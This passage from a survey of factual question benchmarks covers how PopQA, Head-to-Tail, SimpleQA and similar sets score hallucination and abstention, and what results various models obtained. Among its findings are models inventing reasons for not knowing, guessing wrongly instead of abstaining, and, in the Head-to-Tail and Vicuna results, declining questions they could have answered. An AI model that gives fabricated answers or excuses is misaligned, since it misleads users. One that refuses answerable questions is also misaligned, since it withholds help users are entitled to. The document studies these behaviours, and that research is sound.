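# Factual question datasets for measuring hallucination and abstention in language models

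## What factual question sets measure and how answers are scored

A factual question dataset is a list of short questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. They count how often the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. Most of these datasets ask closed-book questions, which the model must answer from what it retains in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, without a search engine or a document to read. In this setting, a hallucination is a wrong factual answer that the model gives when it could have abstained.

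### From a triple to a question

Many datasets start from a knowledge base, a database that holds facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Wikidata, which volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, is a common choice. For the triple (George Rankin, occupation, politician), the template "What is [subject]'s occupation?" gives the question "What is George Rankin's occupation?", and the reference answer is "politician". *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from 16 such templates, one for each relation. Because people can have more than one occupation, PopQA accepts every object that Wikidata lists for the subject and relation. It also supplies synonyms for each answer, and *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) notes that this lowers the risk of marking a model down for its phrasing.

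Generating questions from templates takes little effort, but nobody reads the results one by one. The alternative is to have people write the questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions written this way. The writers could not ask "where" Barack and Michelle Obama met, since "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct, so they had to ask "which city" or "which company". The answers must also stay the same over time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) admits only facts that never change or that the question ties to a date, such as the US president in 1995. It also requires that Wikipedia support every answer, on the reasoning that the fact was then probably in a model's training data.

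### Labelling the response

Asked about Rankin, a model may give the right occupation, a wrong one, a partly right one, or none. Either a fixed rule or a second language model grades the response. PopQA uses string matching, which marks a response correct if it contains the exact text of an accepted answer. Wei and colleagues instead showed a ChatGPT model the question, the reference answer and the response, and asked it for one of three labels. A response is "correct" if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it. Any contradiction, even a hedged one, makes it "incorrect". A response that neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it is "not attempted". The table applies both methods to some invented responses.

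| Response about George Rankin | String matching | Three-way grading |
|---|---|---|
| "He was a politician." | correct | correct |
| "Politician, I think, but do check." | correct | correct |
| "He sat in parliament." | correct only if the list of synonyms has that phrase | probably correct |
| "He was a painter, never a politician." | correct | incorrect |
| "Perhaps a painter, though I am not sure." | not correct | incorrect |
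| "I don't know." | not correct | not attempted |

The fourth row is a plain failure of string matching. The last two rows matter more here because a wrong guess and an honest admission of not knowing get the same score, so string matching alone cannot measure abstention. One remedy is to set the wording of a refusal in advance. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) told models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence, then counted those replies and any empty ones. ChatGPT judged the rest and agreed with human readers on 98% of 840 sampled answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each label, and disagreed with two of the grades.

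Such figures are reassuring about ordinary responses, but the label for a borderline response depends on the wording of the grader's instructions. SimpleQA's instructions use the names of Barack Obama's two daughters as an example. Answering only "Malia" is incorrect, but a response that names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other is "not attempted". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth label, "partially correct", for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. If the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, then "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Its grader is also more lenient with hedged guesses. A response that disclaims knowledge and then offers two candidate names is "not attempted", whereas SimpleQA's instructions would label a hedged string of candidates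 incorrect. *Cortex* (2026) uses a grading prompt with three labels that marks incomplete answers wrong. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) counts a wrong answer with stated uncertainty as an error but does not call it a hallucination.

Some refusals contain false statements. One SimpleQA question asks how many years Burt, a character in the series *Severance*, worked in his department. The reference answer is 7, but one model replied that the show never gives the exact number. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found this case by grading each response ten times with increased randomness and reading the responses whose labels differed most. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean dataset modeled on SimpleQA, instructs graders to mark a response incorrect if it gives a made-up reason for not knowing, such as a lack of clear records. Abstention figures are comparable only if the graders follow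 the same rules for such responses.

### What can lie behind a wrong answer

If the model wrongly answers "painter", it may never have learned Rankin's occupation, or it may have learned it and failed to produce it. Storing a fact in the parameters is called encoding, and producing it when asked is called recall. A failure of either can lead to the same wrong answer, as Sun and colleagues point out, so the answer to one question is not enough to determine which occurred.

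An answer may also be marked wrong because the question is ambiguous. PopQA includes the question "In what country is Pierre?", which refers to the capital of South Dakota. A GPT-3 model, an early OpenAI system, answered France, which is hardly evidence that it lacked knowledge about South Dakota. Extra detail removes some of this ambiguity, though a model can fail to use it. *Head-to-Tail* includes a question about who wrote *Choke* "(published in 1996)". The date made the question fair, but GPT-4 wrongly named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods.

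Reference answers can also be wrong. The Jais Team (2026), in *Jais 3*, found an item in an Arabic benchmark that gives 15 as the number of NATO members. The alliance has 32, so a model that answers correctly loses the point. Wei and colleagues estimate that around 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty. One asks when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, a date on which reputable sources disagree. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, had a language model write both questions and answers from Wikipedia pages, and judged 97.2% of the answers they checked to be correct. An error rate of around 3% hardly matters for a model that misses 60% of questions, but it could account for most of the misses of a model that misses only 4%.

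Correct answers and refusals are also imperfect evidence of what a model knows. A model that says "red" whenever a question asks for a colour will sometimes be right, and *When Not to Trust Language Models* found similar behaviour in models. A model may refuse because it lacks the fact or because training has made it reluctant to answer. Bang and colleagues call every refusal on their Wikipedia questions a "false refusal" because they assume that the models were trained on Wikipedia. That assumption is fair, but a model can be trained on a fact without retaining it.

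### Popularity and its proxies

Whether a model retains a fact plausibly depends on how often its training text repeats it. Counting the repetitions takes a lot of computation, and the developers of several models keep their training text private, so researchers instead use proxies to estimate an entity's popularity, meaning how widely known it is. PopQA uses the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) averages the page views of the subject and object. Sun and colleagues use traffic, such as views or votes, where a source records it. Otherwise, they use density, the number of facts or works on record for the entity. Bang and colleagues rank Wikipedia pages by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely links connect a page to all the others.

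*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) checks page views against the average log-probability that each of 22 models assigns to an entity's name, a rough measure of how familiar the name is to the model. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical ordering, averaged 0.70 across the models and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Page views are thus a decent guide to familiarity across many entities but a poor basis for claims about any one of them. The check is imperfect because a name's probability also depends on how ordinary its words are.

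### True answers and faithful answers

"Hallucination" also commonly means unfaithfulness to a document that the user supplied. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where they took place according to the document and answers "Paris", it is right about the world but unfaithful to its source. They call this an intrinsic hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. They distinguish both from factuality, which is agreement with the world. By their definitions, a model whose training ended in 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the latest host city. Closed-book questions come with no document, so they do not test faithfulness.

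Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on the grader's criterion. If a model answers correctly but adds a true detail that the short reference answer lacks, the detail is a hallucination when the criterion is support from the reference, but not when the criterion is truth. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this choice on 900 answers from three small models, which a human annotator had labelled for factual correctness. On the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 as hallucinated when instructed to judge support from the reference, and 20 when instructed to judge truth. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.78. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, mostly made the opposite error and passed answers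 that the annotator had rejected. The main labels come from one person, whose agreement with a second annotator on a subset of 300 was 0.81. Human error may therefore explain part of the remaining disagreement, but the effect of the instructions is far too large to be explained this way.

### The scores

Let *c*, *w* and *p* be the numbers of correct, wrong and partially correct answers, let *d* be the number of questions declined, and let *N* be the total of all four. With three-way grading, *p* is zero. Two hypothetical models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 36 wrong and declines 4. Model B gets 48 right and 2 wrong and declines 50.

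| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 60% | 48% |
| Attempted accuracy (p = 0) | c / (c + w) | 62.5% | 96% |
| F-score (p = 0) | 2c / (2c + 2w + d) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Wrong share | w / N | 36% | 2% |
| Hallucination rate | w / (w + p + d) | 90% | 3.8% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w) / N | 24 | 46 |

A has higher accuracy than B but does worse on every other measure. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the first two rows, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals and simplifies to the formula in the table. A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two numbers than an ordinary average is, so B's low accuracy gives it an F-score of 0.64, while its ordinary average would be 0.72. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a ready-made implementation of both tests, reports the F-score, the two accuracies and the shares of wrong and unattempted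 questions. Its maintainers found that a tight limit on response length lowered the accuracy of one small model, GPT-5 nano, so scores should be reported with the settings used.

The hallucination rate in the table follows Jackson and colleagues, who divide wrong answers by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. Other papers use the same name for different fractions. Sun and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, which gives A 36%, and Bang and colleagues divide by attempted questions, which gives A 37.5%. Published hallucination rates are therefore comparable only when they use the same denominator. The table's version also gives odd results for very accurate models. A model with 98 correct answers, 2 wrong and none declined has a hallucination rate of 100%, though it made as many mistakes as B.

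Wei and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and a penalty of the user's choosing for a wrong answer. The net score used by Jackson and colleagues is the special case where the penalty is 1. The size of the penalty determines whether A or B scores higher. A has 12 more correct answers and 34 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty is below 12/34, or about 0.35 points. A penalty that low may suit a pub quiz. At a penalty of 9, which Wei and colleagues use as an illustration, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are correct. B meets that threshold, and A falls well short of it.

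Accuracy never penalises a guess, and the F-score penalises it only weakly. Wei and colleagues show that a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is above one half. If B guessed on all 50 questions it had declined and got 25 right, its wrong answers would rise from 2 to 27, but its F-score would still rise from 0.64 to 0.73. Its net score would stay at 46.

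## PopQA and Head-to-Tail: knowledge-base questions sorted by popularity

PopQA (2022) and Head-to-Tail (2023) are sets of closed-book questions that researchers generated from knowledge bases and sorted by popularity. The original scores come from models that are long out of date, but researchers still use PopQA and build new tests in the same way.

### Building PopQA

PopQA turns Wikidata triples into questions using one handwritten template for each of 16 relations: occupation, place of birth, genre, father, mother, country, producer, director, screenwriter, composer, author, colour, religion, sport, capital and "capital of". Each record holds the monthly page views of both the subject and the answer (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022, *Dataset Card for PopQA*).

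A plain random draw from Wikidata would consist almost entirely of obscure entities, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* weights the draw toward frequently mentioned subjects. For each triple, the researchers measured the frequency *f* of the subject's names in an 800-megabyte sample of web text and generated a random number *R* between 0 and 1. The triple entered the dataset only if *f* was greater than e^(8*R* − 6). The chance of entry is therefore (ln *f* + 6)/8, limited to the range 0 to 1. Within that range, a name that is ten times as frequent has a chance 29 percentage points higher. Sampling for a relation stopped once it had 2,000 triples. The final set has 14,282 questions.

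Accuracy at a given level of popularity is more informative than accuracy on the whole set. Overall accuracy depends on this weighting, so it does not estimate how much of Wikidata a model knows or how many users' questions it could answer.

The researchers ran the same models on EntityQuestions, a 2021 dataset whose questions are also made from Wikidata triples. Most of its questions concern obscure entities, and its makers estimated popularity from counts of Wikipedia hyperlinks. Because EntityQuestions does not record which Wikidata entity a question refers to, the researchers could assign page views only to the 82% of questions in which the subject's name matched a single entry.

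### Accuracy by popularity and by relation

*When Not to Trust Language Models* reports results for ten models: four from the OPT family, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, four from the GPT-Neo family, with 1.3 to 20 billion, and two versions of GPT-3. Each question was written after "Q:" and followed by "A:". For the OPT and GPT-Neo models, the prompt began with 15 solved examples, one from each relation other than the question's own. The GPT-3 prompts had no examples, because including them would have raised the cost above $3,000.

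GPT-3 answered 35% of PopQA correctly, and the largest GPT-Neo model, with 20 billion parameters, answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, the newer GPT-3 version scored 19%, the 20-billion-parameter model 16% and a 6-billion-parameter model 15%. These figures imply that GPT-3 scored about 41% on the other 10,000 or so questions and the 20-billion-parameter model about 29%, so GPT-3 led by around 13 points on the more popular questions and 3 on the least popular.

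In both datasets, accuracy rose with model size for subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month and stayed roughly level for the rest. The researchers concluded that a larger model can reliably answer questions about somewhat less popular subjects, but that no practical increase in size would make models reliable on much more obscure facts. GPT-3 differed from the other models in its training and prompt as well as its size, so comparing the two GPT-Neo models better isolates the effect of size. The larger one has more than three times as many parameters but scored only one point higher on the least popular questions. Around the same time, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy depended similarly on the number of training documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer.

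Results also varied by relation. The researchers divided each relation's questions into bands of page views, equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, and correlated each band's accuracy with its position. The correlations were roughly 0.4 for the newer GPT-3 version and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model. Accuracy on "director" questions rose steadily with popularity, but accuracy on "country" questions was high at every level of popularity, which would be surprising if the models were retrieving stored facts about obscure places.

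Guessing is the more likely explanation. The spelling of a place name can reveal the country, and a person's name can suggest a nationality. Some names contain the answer. In EntityQuestions, for example, the accepted answer for the capital of the "canton of Marseille-Belsunce" is Marseille. Such names were common among the least popular subjects, so accuracy on capitals was high for the most obscure places, fell for moderately obscure ones and rose again for the best known. Accuracy on obscure subjects therefore overstates how many obscure facts a model has stored, at least for relations where guessing is easy.

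### When a retrieved paragraph helps

If models lack obscure facts, a search engine could supply them. To test this, the researchers placed one paragraph from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia before each question. They tried two search methods: BM25, which looks for matching words, and Contriever, a neural network that compares the question and the paragraph as a whole. With Contriever, a GPT-Neo model of 2.7 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 did without an added paragraph. GPT-3 gained 7 points overall with Contriever, but it also got a substantial number of questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the paragraph.

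| GPT-3's answers with and without Contriever | Share of questions | Paragraph contained an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct both times | 24% | 83% |
| Correct only with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Correct only without the paragraph | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

With the retrieved paragraph, GPT-3 corrected its answers to 17% of the questions but got another 10% wrong that it had answered correctly without it. In those 10%, the search had usually found the wrong page. For example, GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of the film *Black*, but changed its answer to Noel Black after Contriever found a biography of that director. Retrieval helped mainly with questions about unpopular subjects. The new errors had the most effect on popular subjects, where GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval.

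This suggested a rule that *When Not to Trust Language Models* calls Adaptive Retrieval. Each relation has a threshold of page views. The model gets a retrieved paragraph for subjects below the threshold and relies on its parameters for subjects above it. The researchers tried every candidate threshold on 75% of PopQA, kept the most accurate ones, and tested them on the remaining 25%. They averaged the results over 100 random splits.

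The best version used Contriever for questions below the popularity threshold. For questions above it, GPT-3 wrote a background paragraph and then answered, a method called GenRead. Accuracy reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. The rule could also halve the cost of running GPT-3 on PopQA, but it saved only 15% on EntityQuestions, where few subjects were popular enough for the rule to skip the search.

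Page views are a useful but incomplete guide to when GPT-3 needs retrieval. Always choosing the better of the two answers in the table, with and without Contriever, would have scored 51%. The rule also requires the relation and the exact entity in question. PopQA supplies both, but a real user's question would first have to be matched to an entity, which can easily go wrong, as with *Black*.

### Head-to-Tail: three bands and the option to decline

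Unlike PopQA, Head-to-Tail separates refusals from wrong answers, and Sun and colleagues designed it to cover more than PopQA's 16 relations. They took films and television from IMDb, books from Goodreads, academic records from two scholarly databases, and general facts from DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia. Their 18,171 questions come from 423 templates, including 393 for DBpedia that ChatGPT drafted and the researchers corrected. They left out attributes whose values change and, in most sources, entities too new to have a settled popularity.

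Head-to-Tail divides entities into three bands by ranking them by popularity and adding up their scores from the top. The entities that account for the first third of the total are the "head", those that account for the second third are the "torso", and the rest are the "tail". Suppose 12 entities have scores of 8, 4, 2 and 2, followed by eight scores of 1. The total is 24, so the scores in each band must add up to 8. The top entity is the head, the next three are the torso, and the eight with a score of 1 are the tail.

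Head-to-Tail uses equal numbers of head, torso and tail questions for each template, but the three bands differ greatly in size. Ranked by number of IMDb votes, 767 titles are in the head, 4,113 in the torso and 7.5 million, or 99.94%, in the tail. In DBpedia, where popularity is measured by the number of recorded facts about an entity, the tail contains 83% of entities. A tail film may therefore be much more obscure than a tail entity in DBpedia.

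The prompt included instructions to use as few words as possible, the option to reply "unsure", and two solved examples. One question was about the capital of China, and the other was about the capital of "Wernythedia", an invented country, with "unsure" given as the correct answer. The table shows results for three of the 16 models, with attempted accuracy calculated from the other columns. The wrong share is what Sun and colleagues call the hallucination rate.

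| Model | Band | Accuracy | Wrong share | Declined | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.3% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 54% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 35% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 29% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.4% | 14% |
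| LLaMA (33B) | Head | 26.0% | 72.8% | 1.3% | 26% |
| LLaMA (33B) | Torso | 19.8% | 78.7% | 1.5% | 20% |
| LLaMA (33B) | Tail | 8.8% | 88.6% | 2.6% | 9% |

All three models were less accurate on obscure facts, but their rates of wrong answers changed in different directions. GPT-4 declined to answer much more often in the tail, so it gave fewer wrong answers there than in the head. Llama 2 declined at almost the same rate in every popularity band, and it gave more wrong answers as the facts became more obscure. LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, hardly ever declined.

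A smaller share of GPT-4's responses were wrong in the tail than in the head, but when it did answer, it was right only 54% of the time in the tail, compared with 63% in the head. Its extra refusals therefore only partly made up for what it did not know. By the AA-Omniscience definition, its hallucination rate was 39% in the head and 20% in the tail, which makes GPT-4 look twice as trustworthy on the facts where its answers were least reliable.

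In line with PopQA, the larger LLaMA models improved more on common facts. Between the 7-billion and 65-billion-parameter versions, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 25.9% in the head (about 7 points) and from 5.4% to 8.7% in the tail (about 3 points). The tail gained more relative to its starting accuracy, so whether size "mainly" helps with popular facts depends partly on whether one compares absolute or relative gains.

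The popularity of the relation, as opposed to the entity, had no consistent effect on accuracy. GPT-4 was more accurate on questions about common relations, and ChatGPT on questions about rare ones. This may be because, as Sun and colleagues suggest, knowledge bases tend to record rare relations for famous entities, which are widely written about.

### What a refusal meant

A refusal is valuable if it replaces a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues tested some models both before and after instruction tuning, which allows a rough check of whether this happens. Falcon-Instruct (40B) declined to answer 57% of all questions, compared with 48% for the original Falcon. Both had an accuracy of 10.8%, so the additional refusals replaced wrong answers.

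Vicuna (13B), a version of LLaMA (13B) with further training, declined questions less selectively. It declined 28% of the questions where LLaMA had declined 1%, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 9.2%. Attempted accuracy also fell, from about 15% to 13%. If Vicuna had declined mainly the questions it was likely to get wrong, attempted accuracy would have risen. The training seems to have made it decline more questions in general, regardless of whether it was likely to answer them correctly.

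GPT-4 also declined many questions that it could answer, because its confidence was low. On the most popular tenth of the head questions about films, it answered "unsure" to 23%, which fell to 15% when the prompt asked for its best guess. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 68.8% and the share of wrong answers from 13.5% to 16.7%, so the new attempts were right more often than wrong.

The researchers also tried replacing the question about China with a solved example from the same template as the question they were about to ask. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 29.4% to 38.3% in the head and from 9.5% to 15.4% in the tail, but its share of wrong answers also rose, by 7.5 and 9.7 percentage points. It attempted more questions in both bands, and a little over half of the additional answers were right in the head, compared with under two-fifths in the tail. The three bands ranked in the same order under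 every prompt the researchers tried, but the accuracy in each band depends partly on the prompt.

### Faults in the questions

PopQA's question about George Rankin's occupation gives no dates, country or other detail, so a model that accurately describes a different George Rankin can still be marked wrong. *When Not to Trust Language Models* gives Michael Shelley as another example. The intended person is a singer-songwriter, but Contriever retrieved the page of an applied mathematician with the same name. "Mathematician" is a true answer to the question as written, but string matching rejects it.

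Shared names can also distort the comparison between common and obscure facts. The page views used to measure popularity are those of the entity the question intends. If that entity has a famous namesake, a model will probably answer about the namesake, and the error is counted as ignorance of an obscure fact. Ambiguous questions may therefore explain some of the drop in accuracy for less popular entities. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because Head-to-Tail also finds a drop, even though it reduces ambiguity by adding a date or a well-known work to many of its questions.

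An answer based on the wrong entity can also be scored as correct. For the question about Pierre, the capital of South Dakota, Contriever retrieved a page about an American basketball player with that surname. GPT-3 answered that Pierre was from the United States, which counted as correct.

When a question has several true answers, accurate grading depends on how complete the knowledge base is. PopQA lists Robert Rodriguez as the producer of the film *The Faculty*. GPT-3 first named Elizabeth Avellan and Rodriguez, and the response passed because string matching found his name. When given a retrieved paragraph, it named only Avellan and was marked wrong. If she did produce the film, as both responses imply, the second answer was incomplete but hardly a hallucination. Errors in Wikidata also cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

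Templates also produce questions that few people would ask. Head-to-Tail includes "What profession does Tj Singh (known for John Carter (2012)) have?" The correct answer is visual effects, and GPT-4's was "actor". The choice of templates can matter as much as the choice of entities. When Sun and colleagues kept only the relations that users were likely to ask about, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 21% to 39% on books but barely changed on films.

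"Actor" is what one would guess about a stranger in the film business, and Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, offer an account of how a model could acquire such habits. Suppose that the training text contains two facts with the same relation *p*: subject *s*₁ with answer *o*₁, which appears ξ₁ times, and subject *s*₂ with answer *o*₂, which appears ξ₂ times. They describe training as raising the sum

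ξ₁ P(*o*₁ | *s*₁, *p*) + ξ₂ P(*o*₂ | *s*₂, *p*).

If ξ₁ is hundreds of times larger than ξ₂, a model can make the sum almost as large as possible while ignoring the subject. It learns which answer usually goes with the relation and gives it for both subjects. Their example is a model that names Rome as the capital of Arno, where the correct answer is Florence. (Arno was a department of Napoleon's empire. Most readers will know only the river, so the question is also ambiguous.)

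The argument is plausible but simplified, because training maximises the logarithm of each probability, which falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. Ignoring the rare fact entirely would therefore increase a model's loss more than the sum suggests.

The popularity of the answer deserves as much attention as that of the subject. A question about which country a village is in has an obscure subject but a famous answer, which a model may guess. A question about a film star's mother has a famous subject and, usually, an obscure answer. The PopQA paper uses only the subject's page views, so that failure can be predicted from the question alone. That makes sense for deciding when to search, but it groups questions with easily guessed answers with those whose answers are hard to guess. PopQA stores page views for both the subject and the answer, so their effects can be separated.

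### Other languages and newer models

Small models still do poorly on PopQA. Liu and colleagues tested the base versions of three models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Qwen3-4B answered 13.1% of the questions correctly, Qwen3-8B 16.3% and Llama3-8B 23.7%. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model scored 25% in 2022, though with a different prompt.

They also used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations instead of one. The candidates included the correct answer for 31.6%, 37.1% and 48.7% of the questions, at least twice the accuracy in each case. So a wrong first answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing from the parameters. But some of these hits must be luck, since a list of candidate colours will often include the right one.

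PopQA and the prompts in Head-to-Tail are in English. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) links Wikidata facts to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia, and tests GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B on 2,000 of these facts. The sample has 500 facts of each of four types, spread over three tiers of languages, from most to least resourced. GPT-4o was wrong on 22.4% of the English questions, 35.7% of those in the second tier and 44.1% in the third. Qwen did somewhat worse in each tier. GPT-4o's English errors were most frequent on dates and periods (34.2%) and on relations between people or organisations (31.7%), and least frequent on locations (12.8%). Of all the wrong answers, 34% confused one entity with another, often because of similar names.

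These figures need some care because one table gives 22.4% as the result for English, while another gives it for the whole first tier, which elsewhere in the paper has ten languages. The test also has no measure of popularity, and its questions were all built from the English name of the relation, so the tiers may differ in how obscure their subjects are as much as in language. Still, the results show that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave wrong answers to more than a fifth of simple questions about facts from Wikidata and rarely abstained. Both models declined fewer than 3% of the questions overall, whereas the older GPT-4 declined 49% in Head-to-Tail. The two tests used different questions and different prompts. Shen and colleagues asked only the question, while Sun and colleagues told the model to say "unsure".

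Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *KGHaluBench* that an invitation to abstain affects some models more than others. Their test draws random entities from Wikidata and asks for an overview of about 200 words that must include three specified facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. Each question also gives a person's years of birth and death, or the entity's type if it is not a person, which removes much of the ambiguity found in PopQA. The instructions tell every model to say so if it lacks enough information about the entity. Among 25 models, GPT-4.1 abstained on 0.3% of the questions, GPT-5 on 10%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 37% and GPT-5 mini on 50%.

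Robertson and colleagues estimate popularity from seven signals, including page views, the length of the Wikipedia page and the number of facts in Wikidata. They combine these with the type of entity and the relations in the question to get a difficulty between 0 and 1. On questions not used in the fitting, the rank correlation between this difficulty and the models' scores was −0.40. Popularity and relation together still moderately predicted what models would miss, in a group that included systems from 2025.

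Accuracy is then adjusted using the difficulty estimate, so a model's score goes up in proportion if a run's 150 questions are harder than average. The adjustment had little effect because random draws of 150 questions are nearly equal in difficulty. It moved the average score from 45.30% to 45.25% and reduced the typical variation between runs from 2.57 points to 2.45. The adjusted score makes runs slightly more comparable, but unlike separate scores for each band, it doesn't show how much worse a model does on obscure entities.

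The score also reflects abstention as well as knowledge, since each correct fact earns one point out of three and so does an abstention. GPT-5 came first with 65.6%, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 63.6%. Without the points for abstaining, GPT-5 would have had about 62% and GPT-4.1 about 63.5%, so GPT-4.1 probably supplied slightly more correct facts. GPT-5 mini got a third of its 49.6% from abstaining. The grading is also noisy. Its first stage, which checks whether a response is about the right entity, agreed with human readers only 78 to 79% of the time. Omitted facts count as incorrect, so a low score can reflect missing facts as well as invented ones.

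## Obscure facts, training documents and model size

Accuracy on PopQA rises with page views, but page views measure how often people read about a subject, not how often it appears in the text a model learns from. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents from which a model could have learned each fact and compared the count with the model's accuracy.

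### Counting the documents behind a fact

For each question, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. If the question is where Marie Curie was born, a page that mentions both Curie and Warsaw counts. They found these mentions through entity linking, in which software uses context to identify which entity a name refers to. A plain search for "Paris" would return pages about the city in Texas and the Trojan prince as well as the French capital.

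Accuracy rose with this count. The pattern held for several question sets, including the trivia collection TriviaQA, for several bodies of training text, and for models of different sizes, including one with 176 billion parameters. The count only approximates how many documents state the fact, because a page can mention Curie and Warsaw without saying that she was born there, and the software sometimes tags the wrong entity. One theory of hallucination deals specifically with facts that the training text states only once.

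The correlation might also arise because questions about well-documented facts are easier. To rule this out, Kandpal and colleagues took some of the questions, removed the relevant documents from the training text, and retrained a model. Accuracy on those questions fell. The questions had not changed, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. Few researchers can repeat this test, because it requires access to the training text and the money to train a model twice.

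### Famous and obscure names with matching birth dates

A document count rises with the popularity of both the subject and the answer, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) held the answers constant. They compiled four sets of 100 names, with each set appearing on the web at a different frequency, and matched the birth dates across the sets so that no set had dates that were easier to guess. They then asked models for the dates.

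The experiment is part of a wider argument that a model trained to predict the next word remains sensitive to how probable a text is, even when the task has only one right answer. For instance, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. If this argument is right, models should give fewer correct birthdays for people with rarer names, as happened in the experiment.

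So the popularity of the subject matters even when the answers are equally common. The design cannot separate familiarity with a name from exposure to the fact, because a person whose name appears often on the web probably also has more pages that give their birthday. The retraining test comes closer because it removes pages that mention both entities but can leave other pages about the subject in the training text.

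### Seven tiers of obscurity

Neither experiment covers recent models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 closed-book questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Li, the sole author, is the chief scientist of Pine AI, a company that makes AI assistants. He published the paper in April 2026 and later revised the questions and scoring in response to criticism.

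GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in the two easiest tiers. About 82% of the questions it wrote were easy, however the prompt described the difficulty, so most of the harder questions come from Wikidata (557) and from databases of computer scientists (345). A question in the easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, one in the fifth asks for the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and one in the seventh asks which country contains Tadekho Hill. The questions about computer scientists ask for a person's subfield and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author, and include an instruction to say so if the model does not know the person. The right subfield without evidence earns half a point.

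A wrong answer and a refusal both score zero. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six models in each tier. The last column is the average of the seven tiers.

| Model | Parameters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 71 billion | 99 | 99 | 81 | 57 | 22 | 5 | 2 | 52.2 |
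| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99 | 99 | 96 | 89 | 64 | 23 | 10 | 68.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | undisclosed | 99 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 91 | 60 | 20 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 67 | 20 | 82.6 |

Among open models, whose parameters anyone can download, accuracy depends most on size in the fourth tier. It rises there by about 30 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 7 points in the easiest tier, where most models already score near the maximum.

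The seventh tier measures knowledge poorly. SmolLM2-360M, a tiny model that almost never declines to answer, scores 18% there, close to GPT-5.5's 20%, but only 13% on the far easier third tier. It is presumably guessing. "Canada" is a reasonable guess for the location of an unknown hill, and naming a plausible subfield earns half a point.

### From accuracy to parameter count

Across 93 open models, Li fitted a straight line between average accuracy *A* and the logarithm of the number of parameters *N*, in billions:

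*A* = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ *N*

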